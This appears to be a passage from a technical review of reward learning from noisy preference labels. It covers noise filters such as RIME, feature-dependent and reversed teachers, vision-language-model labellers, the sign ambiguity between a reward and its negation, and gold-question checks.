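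HSBC, the method Xie and colleagues introduce, starts with many candidate reward functions, keeps those that agree with enough of the teacher's answers in each batch, and eliminates the rest. If the threshold is eight out of ten, the true reward survives as long as no batch contains more than two mistakes. Requiring agreement with every answer would let one mistake permanently eliminate the true reward.

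This guarantee is strict. A teacher who errs independently 20% of the time makes at least three mistakes in about a third of batches of ten, so the true reward would have only a 2% chance of remaining after ten batches. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues generally set HSBC's allowance to the actual error rate, although an allowance of 30% also worked when 20% of the labels were wrong. With 30% of labels wrong, HSBC scored 417 on a walking task, compared with 277 for a method that learned rewards as PEBBLE does and 473 for planning with the true reward. They didn't compare HSBC with RIME.

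### Newer methods

Huang and colleagues found that TREND beats RIME. Two other recent methods avoid a simple choice between keeping and discarding preferences. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train several reward models and combine them differently for different behaviour, because a single model has to average conflicting preferences. They report better results than strong single-model methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives suspect labels less weight when training language models. It builds on a technique that learns to weight each label according to the size of its loss.

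In January 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das still described RIME as the state of the art for filtering uniform noise and chose it as the main method to test against feature-dependent errors.

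## When errors depend on what the teacher sees: the feature-dependent noise study

Uniform noise suits a filter like RIME because many of the mistakes fall on easy questions, where they stand out. Li, Kethireddy and Das studied less conspicuous errors, using scripted teachers that each make mistakes on a particular kind of pair, such as two nearly identical walks. They measured how well a learner does with RIME, which discards or reverses labels that are unlikely under its reward model, and with three methods that have no filter.

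### The noise function and the teachers

Let $T_o$ be the oracle's answer and $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ the probability that the faulty teacher reverses it. The faulty teacher's answer is then

$$T_n(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = T_o(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)\,\big(1-N(\tau_1,\tau_2)\big) + T_o(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\,N(\tau_1,\tau_2).$$

If the oracle prefers $\tau_1$ and $N$ is 0.3, the faulty teacher prefers $\tau_1$ 70% of the time. The study's new teachers differ in which comparisons have a high $N$.

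| Teacher | Pairs it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Distance | Segments whose recorded states and actions are most alike |
| VAE | Segments that are most alike after a neural network has compressed them |
| Magnitude | Segments that differ in the size of their movements, such as the torques at the joints |
| Uncertainty (or margin) | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores |
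| Adversarial | Pairs on which a wrong label would look most plausible to the reward model |
| Hybrids | Pairs that rank high on a mixture of uncertainty and one of the first three criteria |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that learns to summarise data in fewer numbers. For the HalfCheetah task, it reduces a segment from 1,150 numbers to 128.

A hybrid teacher gives each pair a weighted score, $\alpha \cdot \text{score}_f + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{score}_u$, where $f$ is the behavioural criterion and $u$ is the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, one pair scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.3 for uncertainty, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. The distance teacher would err on the first pair before the second, but the distance hybrid would err on the second pair first because its weighted score is 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the first.

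These teachers are motivated by human confusion, but several of them make errors that confusion wouldn't produce. Li and colleagues set a cut-off to get the error rate they want, and the uncertainty teacher is always wrong below it. A person who can't tell two clips apart guesses, and is right about half the time. To be wrong on 40% of all pairs, that person would have to guess on 80% of them. The scripted teachers are therefore a harsher test than ordinary indecision, and are closer to a person who consistently misreads a certain kind of clip.

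The magnitude teacher has a different peculiarity. Its formula is

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta \log(1+|\Delta|)\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\Delta$ is the average size of the movements in the first segment minus that in the second. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, the chance of an error is 80%. If the same two segments appear in the opposite order, $\Delta$ is −3 and the chance falls to 20%, although the definition of $N$ assumes that order makes no difference. The program also caps the number of errors in each batch. Since the order of two clips is arbitrary, the reward model will often see correct labels for the kind of pair this teacher is supposed to get wrong, which may be one reason its errors turned out to be fairly mild.

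### Results on walking and running

The main experiments use three simulated robots from DMControl, a collection of movement tasks. Walker is a two-legged robot that should walk, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged body that should run, and Quadruped is a four-legged robot that should walk. The learner received 1,000 comparisons on the first two tasks and 4,000 on Quadruped. Li and colleagues tested error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs of each combination. The table gives RIME's average final return (the total reward in an episode) and the standard deviation across runs.

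| Teacher | HalfCheetah, 30% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 30% wrong | Quadruped, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 | 363 ± 177 | 313 ± 194 |
| Distance | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 | 517 ± 228 | 214 ± 135 |
| VAE | 369 ± 163 | 212 ± 107 | 663 ± 173 | 230 ± 152 |
| Magnitude | 440 ± 86 | 114 ± 68 | 625 ± 94 | 216 ± 70 |
| Uncertainty | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 | 498 ± 130 | 195 ± 118 |
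| Adversarial | 408 ± 139 | 26 ± 36 | 550 ± 157 | 85 ± 34 |
| Distance hybrid | 295 ± 132 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 369 ± 169 | 156 ± 129 |
| VAE hybrid | 433 ± 181 | 251 ± 150 | 267 ± 144 | 150 ± 57 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 403 ± 50 | 79 ± 73 | 338 ± 201 | 130 ± 67 |

On HalfCheetah at a 40% error rate, RIME still learned something under uniform noise but almost nothing with the uncertainty teacher or the distance hybrid. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

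Across the four error rates, structured errors led to a lower average return than uniform ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. At a 30% error rate, Walker's average return was higher with six of the eight structured teachers than with uniform noise, and nearly twice as high with the VAE teacher.

At a 10% error rate, structured noise was harder than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. Li and colleagues cite this figure when discussing the hybrids, but it covers all eight structured teachers. The three hybrids alone were harder in all nine of their comparisons. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because all eight teachers on a given task are compared with the same five uniform runs. If those runs went unusually well by chance, every structured teacher would look harmful. Individual gaps at this error rate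 are also often small. On HalfCheetah, RIME scored 652 ± 84 with uniform noise and 550 ± 222 with the uncertainty teacher, but five runs of each are too few to rule out chance.

One of the hybrids produced the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate. The magnitude hybrid was the lowest in four of those ten. The researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ for it and kept a separate one for each task and error rate. Uniform noise has no such setting, so part of this hybrid's difficulty may come from the search over $\alpha$.

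On three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, structured noise led to lower scores than uniform noise in all 15 comparisons at a 10% error rate. With the hammer, for example, RIME earned 4,058 ± 824 under uniform noise and 1,378 ± 1,176 with the distance teacher. The magnitude teacher again gave different results as errors became more common. On the button task at 40%, RIME earned 2,907 ± 704 with this teacher, more than twice the 1,238 ± 934 under uniform noise. For the walking robots, Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to associate large torques with bad labels, and more easily when there are more bad labels to learn from. On the arms, the teacher's errors depend on gripper movement instead of torque.

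### Why some errors are cheap and others are not

Two walks that are almost the same usually have almost the same true reward, so a teacher who prefers a walk worth 20.0 to one worth 20.1 misleads the learner very little. Such errors also lead to contradictory answers. Suppose three gaits are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher reverses its answer only for neighbours. It then prefers the first gait to the second and the second to the third, but correctly prefers the third to the first. No set of scores fits all three answers, and the clear, correct comparison can limit how far the errors distort the reward model.

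Similar behaviours can still differ in value, however. In the hammer task, a difference of a centimetre may determine whether the head hits the nail, which could explain why the distance teacher did so much more damage there than on Walker.

The uncertainty teacher makes its mistakes on pairs that the reward model scores about equally, and the model may score a fall and a good step about equally simply because it has been trained on too few examples of either. A mistake on such a pair can be very harmful, and small-loss selection will probably miss it. If the model gives the correct answer a 55% chance, the correct label has a loss of 0.60 and the wrong label a loss of 0.80. RIME's cut-off on the two-legged walking task ended at 0.97 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a filter set there would keep either label.

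Once the model has trained on the wrong label, it may become confident that falling is better. The pair is then no longer close, so the teacher answers the next question of this kind correctly. But that answer contradicts the model's prediction, so RIME may discard it as a mistake. A method without a filter would train on the correct label and could recover. This account fits one of the sharpest contrasts in the data, the distance hybrid on HalfCheetah at 40%, where RIME scored 0.04 and PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 280 ± 206.

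The adversarial teacher chooses errors that fit the reward model's existing predictions. On Walker, it was still easier to learn from than uniform noise at every error rate. A label that agrees with the model changes it very little, so these errors mostly confirm existing mistakes and create fewer new ones.

Image classifiers offer a simpler case of a network learning an error as a rule. *Co-teaching* and its successors rely on networks fitting correct labels first, but *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks fit people's wrong labels more readily than artificial ones at the same error rate. People tend to mislabel misleading pictures, and a network can learn the same misleading features. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared networks trained with and without particular examples, and found that networks would predict more of the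 human errors than of the artificial ones even without training on those examples. Many of these human errors involved deer labelled as horses. Such labels have small losses, so a filter will usually keep them. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) had already found that feature-dependent errors harmed classifiers more than errors that depended only on the picture's class.

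### Does a filter still help?

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF with the same kinds of noise. They report that RIME was "not consistently the best" in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but they don't explain how they counted. By average final return, at least one of the other three methods beat RIME in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 of 32 on Walker (50%) and 9 of 32 on Quadruped (28%).

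Even these lower figures compare RIME with the best of three rivals, but someone choosing an algorithm in advance needs to know how RIME compares with each rival separately. The next table counts the cases in which PEBBLE or RUNE finished with a higher average than RIME, excluding uniform and adversarial noise.

| Task | PEBBLE ahead of RIME | RUNE ahead of RIME |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
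| Walker | 8 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Quadruped | 4 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

Both unfiltered methods usually beat RIME on HalfCheetah, but RIME was ahead in most cases on the other two robots. On the Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE led in only 9 of 48 cases, seven of them on the hammer task. The abstract says that a method without a filter can outperform a noise-robust one "in majority settings", which is true for HalfCheetah but not for the experiments as a whole. The filter doesn't account for all of RIME's lead elsewhere, since RIME's warm start helps even when every label is correct.

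SURF often did worst. It labels some of its own training data with the reward model, so it can multiply the teacher's errors.

Which errors seem hard also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah, the distance hybrid was harder than uniform noise for RIME but easier for PEBBLE at every error rate. The magnitude hybrid was more consistently harmful, giving PEBBLE a lower return than uniform noise in 11 of 12 cases across the three robots.

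### Vision-language models as teachers

Vision-language models make errors that nobody has programmed. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model described two images and how they differed in relation to the goal, then chose the better one. If its answer was uncertain, the program dropped the pair. In Cart Pole, the better image shows the rod closer to upright. In Meta-World's soccer task, a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal.

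| Task and model | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Cart Pole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Cart Pole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got nearly half its answers wrong but still taught Cart Pole far better than uniform noise did at the same error rate. Most of its mistakes were on similar images, such as two rods leaning in opposite directions at almost the same angle. A teacher with an average error rate of 46% can still be reliable on pairs that are less alike. For example, if four fifths of the pairs were close and the model was wrong on 55% of them, it would be wrong on only about 9% of the rest.

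For the two larger models, uniform noise gave the better Cart Pole result. But the researchers ran these models with only one seed, so the differences could be due to chance. They also say that the smallest model produced the fastest learning, although its final return was the lowest of the three.

Agents did not learn the soccer task successfully from any model's feedback or from feedback with uniform noise. In one example, the model reported that the ball was out of view when it was already in the goal. A closer look at the image might have caught that mistake, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that a flat image from a fixed camera may lack the information needed to give the correct label. It adds that two images can each be better in a different respect, for example if the robot has firmer control of an object in one and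 the object is nearer the goal in the other.

Other studies of such teachers suggest that ambiguous pairs cause much of the problem. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which limits the effect of any one wrong label. Learning from the model's preferences improved only slightly, which the paper takes as a sign that ambiguous pairs did more harm than wrong labels. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong on some tasks, and learners did better without the pairs that the model had labeled equal.

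### Methods for errors with a pattern

Pairs that are known to confuse the teacher can be left out of training or given less weight. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker with errors on similar segments, adding a step to RIME that removes or down-weights the most similar pairs. When they matched the share of pairs kept to the true share of correct labels, the learner consistently beat ordinary RIME. Keeping only the least similar half, without using the error rate, helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. The test favors this method because the rule for removing pairs closely matches the rule that generates the teacher's errors. A real user would first have to discover what confuses the teacher.

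It may be easier to avoid asking confusing questions. *SENIOR* (2025) presents a method that favours pairs of segments with clearly different movements. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes one that learns a map of behaviour in which clearly distinguishable segments lie far apart and ambiguous ones lie close together. It reports better results than earlier methods with both scripted and human teachers. Both methods address errors on similar pairs, but they don't help when a teacher misjudges two obviously different gaits. They also conflict with PEBBLE's strategy of asking about pairs on which the reward model is uncertain.

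Newer methods for language models estimate how unreliable each label is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a reward model that gives every reply an average score and a standard deviation. It divides the difference between two averages by the combined spread, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. If one reply leads by 2 points and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that people will prefer it 92% of the time. If both are 3, the prediction drops to 68%, so a contrary label is less surprising. However large the spread, the prediction for the reply with the higher average never falls below 50%, so the model can represent people who guess on certain questions but not people who usually get them wrong.

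Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow for that possibility. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Let $p$ be the probability that the better-informed, undistorted judgement would favour the recorded choice, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that something reversed the label of this particular pair. The recorded label then has probability

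$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

A small additional model estimates $\varepsilon$ from the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model scores them. If the estimate is below 0.5, the language model learns the preference given by the label. At 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 the language model learns the opposite preference.

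Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in two collections according to a pattern in these features. On HH_Golden, where good and bad replies are easy to tell apart, their method picked the better reply 98.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO and 62.0% for the best competing method. On the harder UltraFeedback collection, the figures were 70.8%, 51.9% and 54.1%. Their method was at a disadvantage because they let it use only the length of the replies. However, they created the errors with the same kind of formula that the method used to look for them, and human mistakes may follow a pattern that none of these features captures.

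The labels alone also fit two opposite explanations. The recorded choice has a probability of 0.74 whether $p$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, or $p$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8. To address this, Xu and colleagues first train the language model on the labels as they stand, then fit the error model to what it has learned. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, this initial training raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to between 97% and 99%. Like small-loss selection, it relies on the network learning the right rule first.

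## One teacher who is consistently wrong

If a learner has a single teacher who reverses most answers, nothing in the labels themselves gives this away.

### Two explanations for every answer

Suppose a robot's steady walk earns a reward of 5 and its stumble earns 2. A teacher who wants steady walking and is right 90% of the time will choose the walk 90% of the time. A second teacher wants the robot to stumble, so the walk earns −5 and the stumble −2. But this teacher reverses 90% of their answers, so they also choose the walk 90% of the time.

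The two teachers would match on every other pair as well. The Bradley–Terry model shows why if it includes a number $\alpha$ for the teacher's reliability:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^0))}}.$$

$\alpha$ is positive for a teacher who usually picks the better segment and negative for one who usually picks the worse. Changing the sign of both $\alpha$ and $R$ leaves their product, and therefore every probability, unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) points out that both versions fit the labels equally well, but that a learner that maximises $R$ will do the opposite of one that maximises $-R$.

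Extra labels can't settle the question, because each one is equally probable under both explanations. A designer who starts out 95% sure that the teacher is usually right, and considers $R$ and $-R$ equally plausible as goals, will still be 95% sure after a million labels.

### A hundred labels, seventy of them wrong

In an idealised example, such a teacher compares 100 pairs of clips and gets a random 70 of them wrong. The filter is set to an error rate of 40%, so it keeps the 60 labels that best fit a network trained from scratch.

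1. The 70 wrong labels all support the same reversed rule, and only 30 labels contradict it, so the network learns the reversed rule first.
2. If the network is 80% confident in that rule, each wrong label has a loss of 0.22 and each correct label has a loss of 1.61.
3. The program keeps 60 of the labels with a loss of 0.22, all of them wrong.
4. It discards the other 10 wrong labels and all 30 correct ones.

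Filtering lowers the share of correct labels from 30% to zero and the average signal from −0.4 to −1, on a scale where a perfect teacher gives 1. A program that also reverses the most suspicious labels makes things worse. With CANDERE-COACH's formula and $r=0.6$, it would turn 24 of the correct labels into wrong ones and train on 84 labels, all of them wrong.

A second network doesn't help, because it learns the same reversed rule from the same labels. The training loss doesn't reveal the error either, because the labels left after filtering are perfectly consistent with each other.

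Real networks sort labels less cleanly, but the symmetry remains. On TREND's hammer task, filtering raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. If someone had flipped every label in that dataset, the same filtering would have cut the share from 40% to about 20%.

### The same labels with a pretrained classifier

Now suppose the classifier has already learned the correct rule from clean labels, as in CANDERE-COACH. Its losses are small on the 30 correct labels and large on the 70 wrong ones, so it ranks them correctly. The numbers of labels the program keeps and reverses still depend on the error rate it assumes. The table again uses $r=0.6$ and assumes each classifier ranks the labels perfectly by the rule it has learned.

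| Assumed error rate | Labels kept | Labels reversed | Correct after filtering, pretrained classifier | Correct after filtering, classifier trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 18 | 48 of 88 (55%) | 0 of 88 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 54 of 84 (64%) | 0 of 84 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0 of 80 |
| 70% | 30 | 42 | 72 of 72 (100%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |

At an assumed error rate of 40%, the program keeps 30 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, which cancel out. All the improvement comes from reversing another 24 wrong labels. At an assumed rate of 30%, it keeps more wrong labels than correct ones, so without reversal the learner would still move in the wrong direction.

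The last row shows that using the correct error rate isn't enough to make a classifier accurate when it is trained from scratch. A designer who knew that 70% of the labels were wrong could reverse them all before training, which would leave only 30% wrong. But the designer would need outside evidence to know that the error rate is above one half.

Real classifiers are also much less reliable than this one. In Cart Pole at a 30% error rate, Li and colleagues found that fixed classifiers pretrained on 30 and 35 clean situations raised the share of correct verdicts from 70% to only about 80% and 85%, respectively. If the classifier keeps learning from the filtered labels, a mixture as poor as 48 correct and 40 wrong could gradually erode what it learned from the clean set.

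### Goals and errors cannot both be read from behaviour

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, including their answers. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be a weak player trying to win or a skilled one losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this in general form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then $p(R)$. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

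Even this observer can't work out $R$, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the observer does to help, the shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

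Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person has no goals and just happens to behave this way.
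- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always fail.

Their result for reversed goals applies directly to a reversed teacher. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do an inverted planner and $-R$, and a program for the second pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs. "Choose the clip with the higher reward" and "choose the clip with the lower reward" are about equally short instructions, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

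Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. A single reversed teacher is an easier case. If the errors are random, one normative assumption is enough to choose between $R$ and $-R$, namely that the teacher is right more often than not. Human biases are much more varied. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. An observer would have to decide how much of each price reflected the person's taste and how much reflected the number.

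### Replies to the result

The part of the argument about absurd explanations is less secure than the part about reversed goals. It requires the sensible explanation of human behaviour to be longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that human biases are complicated, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors. Critics reply that the sensible explanation could still be the shortest even if all this is true. The absurd explanations contain a complete description of the person's behaviour, and the shortest way to write that description might be to state the person's goals and biases.

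Critics also argue that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a law of nature that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. One reply is that a physicist can test a theory by its predictions, whereas an observer who already predicts a person's behaviour perfectly still has to decide which part of it to help with. The objection also does little to solve the problem of reversed goals. Even if simplicity rules out every absurd explanation, the sensible explanation is almost exactly as simple as the same explanation with the goals reversed.

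In the post *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that the result matters but is no reason to doubt that anyone can know what people want. He describes two scenarios for how much an observer has to assume in practice. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the algorithm can then make sense of the vast amount that people have written about both. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. For instance, Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a matter of taste. In this scenario, an algorithm that starts with the wrong categories might misread everything else, however intelligent it was.

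Replying to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone might eat cake every evening but approve of a robot that puts the cake away. If the underlying preference is the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. Martin expected this comparison to reduce the need for labelled examples, but not remove it. It would expose a teacher who acts sensibly but presses the wrong button, though not one whose actions and feedback are wrong in the same way.

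### When a slightly wrong model of the teacher matters

Most reward-learning methods assume a model of the teacher, such as one who usually picks the better option and makes occasional random mistakes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong the inferred reward can be when this model is slightly inaccurate. The paper studies reward inference from demonstrations rather than preferences, but its mathematics is relevant to preferences too, because a preference is also a choice between two options.

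They first show that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost identically to the model in every situation but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person is extremely likely to choose the exact actions in the dataset, but only if their reward is far from the one the learner will infer. Those actions occupy a tiny part of the possible range, so this bias hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the bias has to target precisely the actions the learner happened to record.

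Their second result applies when behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The error in the inferred reward then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

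Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so more accurate models of people should lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

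When a teacher's error rate is near one half, a small mistake about the teacher can reverse the inferred reward, even within the limit. Suppose the better clip is worth 1 more than the other, and the model assumes a teacher who chooses it 55% of the time, but the real teacher chooses it 45% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02, but the learner infers a difference of −1 instead of 1, a squared error of 4. The limit is also about 4, because such an unreliable teacher's answers depend only weakly on the reward, which makes $c$ about 0.01.

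Hong and colleagues found no such sudden failures. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others who cared too much about immediate rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and had the learner infer the position of the landing pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled piloting would infer the wrong position. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from a skilled pilot toward one trained on the recordings, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

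These tests are encouraging about common biases, but they cover a favourable kind of mistake because the blended model moves straight towards the human data. A designer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't count on improving it in that direction. Hong and colleagues also cite Chan and colleagues, who found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one if the learner knows the type of bias. Similarly, a teacher whose feedback is known to be reversed is as useful as a good one.

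### A teacher who is wrong about one kind of clip

A teacher may judge walking correctly but mix up good and bad climbing whenever both clips show stairs. If the teacher gives preferences, comparing clips of stairs with clips of level ground can reveal the error. Suppose the teacher correctly prefers a good climb to a level walk and the level walk to a bad climb, but also prefers the bad climb to the good one. These three preferences are circular, so at least one must be wrong.

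A single circle doesn't show which answer is wrong. If ten different level walks each produce a circle, all ten circles contain the comparison between the two climbs. Reversing that one answer removes every contradiction, while any other fix requires changing at least ten answers. But if the program only compares climbs with climbs, no circle appears, and the ambiguity between $R$ and $-R$ returns for the stairs alone. Good-or-bad verdicts on single actions contain no comparisons between regions.

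Hosseini and colleagues describe two projects in which a teacher's expertise varies with the situation. Czempin and colleagues learn how much to trust each annotator in each situation, but the trust they assign can't be negative, and they use a trusted set of labels to choose the final model. Daniels and colleagues work with PEBBLE and specify the teachers' areas of expertise in advance. Neither method is designed to find a region where a teacher gives reversed answers.

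### A teacher who changes

If a teacher is right 90% of the time and then starts mixing up the buttons, the learner can detect the change by repeating old questions. A new answer matches the old one 82% of the time if nothing has changed, and 18% of the time after a complete reversal. Five repeated questions are enough to distinguish these cases about 96% of the time. But a teacher who starts out wrong and then corrects the mistake produces the same result.

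A filter tends to side with whichever period came first, so if the early answers were the wrong ones, it discards the teacher's corrections.

A change in a teacher's feedback isn't always a fault, either. A teacher who rewards improvement, as MacGlashan and colleagues' dog trainers did, will become stricter as the learner gets better.

### A teacher with a different aim

Suppose the designer wants a steady walk, but the teacher always labels the faster robot as better. In 80 of 100 pairs, the faster robot is also the steadier one, so the teacher is wrong 20% of the time by the designer's standard. Many filters handle that error rate well, but these errors are systematic. If a network learns "faster is better", all 100 labels will have small losses, and a filter can't use loss to identify the 20 wrong ones.

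More labels would only teach the learner the teacher's aim more precisely. Whether this counts as an error depends on whose aim the learner is supposed to serve, and Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify this.

### Evidence that could break the tie

Several kinds of outside evidence could reveal that a teacher is reversed, and each rests on an assumption of its own.

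| Evidence | Sign of a reversed teacher | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | The teacher usually contradicts the answer key | The key is right and covers similar questions |
| The task's own reward | Following the teacher lowers the reward | The reward reflects the intended goal |
| Other teachers | The teacher usually disagrees with them | Most of the others are right |
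| A recording of an expert | The reward model scores the expert below random behaviour | The expert does what the designer wants |
| The structure of the task | The teacher approves of too many actions | The designer knows roughly how many actions are good |

The last kind needs no extra labels. In Li and colleagues' version of Door Key, only one of seven actions is correct in each situation. A teacher who always gave the opposite verdict would approve of the other six, which would look suspicious once the learner had tried them all. Cart Pole has only two actions, so a perfect teacher and a reversed one each approve of one, and the learner can't distinguish them by counting approved actions.

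### How many known answers are enough

Companies that pay online workers to label pictures or rate search results often can't check every answer, so they commonly include gold questions, whose answers they already know. Workers may have to pass a set of these before they start, and then answer others hidden among the ordinary questions. If a worker misses too many, the company can remove the worker, discard their other labels or give those labels less weight.

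To tell a teacher who is wrong 30% of the time from one who is wrong 70% of the time, a program can ask an odd number of gold questions and check whether the teacher gets most of them right. The table assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent.

| Gold questions | Chance of misjudging the teacher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 21 | 3% |
| 31 | 1% |

The program can ask fewer questions by stopping as soon as the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ by four. This takes about nine questions on average and misjudges the teacher about 3% of the time, whereas a fixed-length test needs 19 questions for the same accuracy. The length of a fixed-length test rises steeply as the two error rates approach one half. For a 5% risk of misjudgement, it needs about 65 questions to distinguish error rates of 40% and 60%, and about 270 to distinguish 45% and 55%.

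Fifteen questions are few for a teacher who will give 1,000 answers, but not for someone like the students who taught RIME's robot to do backflips, each of whom could make at most 100 comparisons.

In the example with 70 wrong labels, the test would probably show that the teacher is usually wrong. The program could then reverse all 100 labels, which would make 70 correct. A network trained from scratch would learn the true rule first, and the filter would keep 60 correct labels without any pretrained classifier. A pass mark used only to dismiss workers would discard this information. It would treat someone who guesses the same way as someone who is always wrong, although reversing the second person's answers would make them all correct.

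### Where known answers fail

Gold questions require someone to know the correct answers, but designers often use a teacher precisely because they can't write down what they want. The easiest questions to include have obvious answers, and these may not be the ones the teacher gets wrong. A teacher who errs on 5% of ordinary pairs but 70% of pairs with a hidden detail would probably get at least 14 of 15 ordinary gold questions right. To find the problem, the designer would have to suspect it already and prepare questions about that detail.

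A teacher with a different aim can pass in the same way. The teacher who prefers speed to steadiness would typically answer 12 of 15 randomly chosen questions correctly. A teacher who wants to mislead the learner could do even better by recognising the gold questions and answering only those honestly. Repeating the same few questions makes them easier to recognise. Testing a teacher only at the start also misses any later change.

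Errors in the answer key weaken the test. If 10% of the key is wrong at random, the number of questions needed for a 5% risk rises from 15 to 25. Consistent errors are more serious. In Yang and colleagues' pen tasks, a key taken from the benchmark's reward would have marked most of the human preferences wrong, even if the people had judged sensibly. And if the person who writes the key shares the teacher's misunderstanding, the teacher will pass with a perfect score.

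## Checking a teacher against the task's own reward: policy shaping, REPaIR and CLEAR

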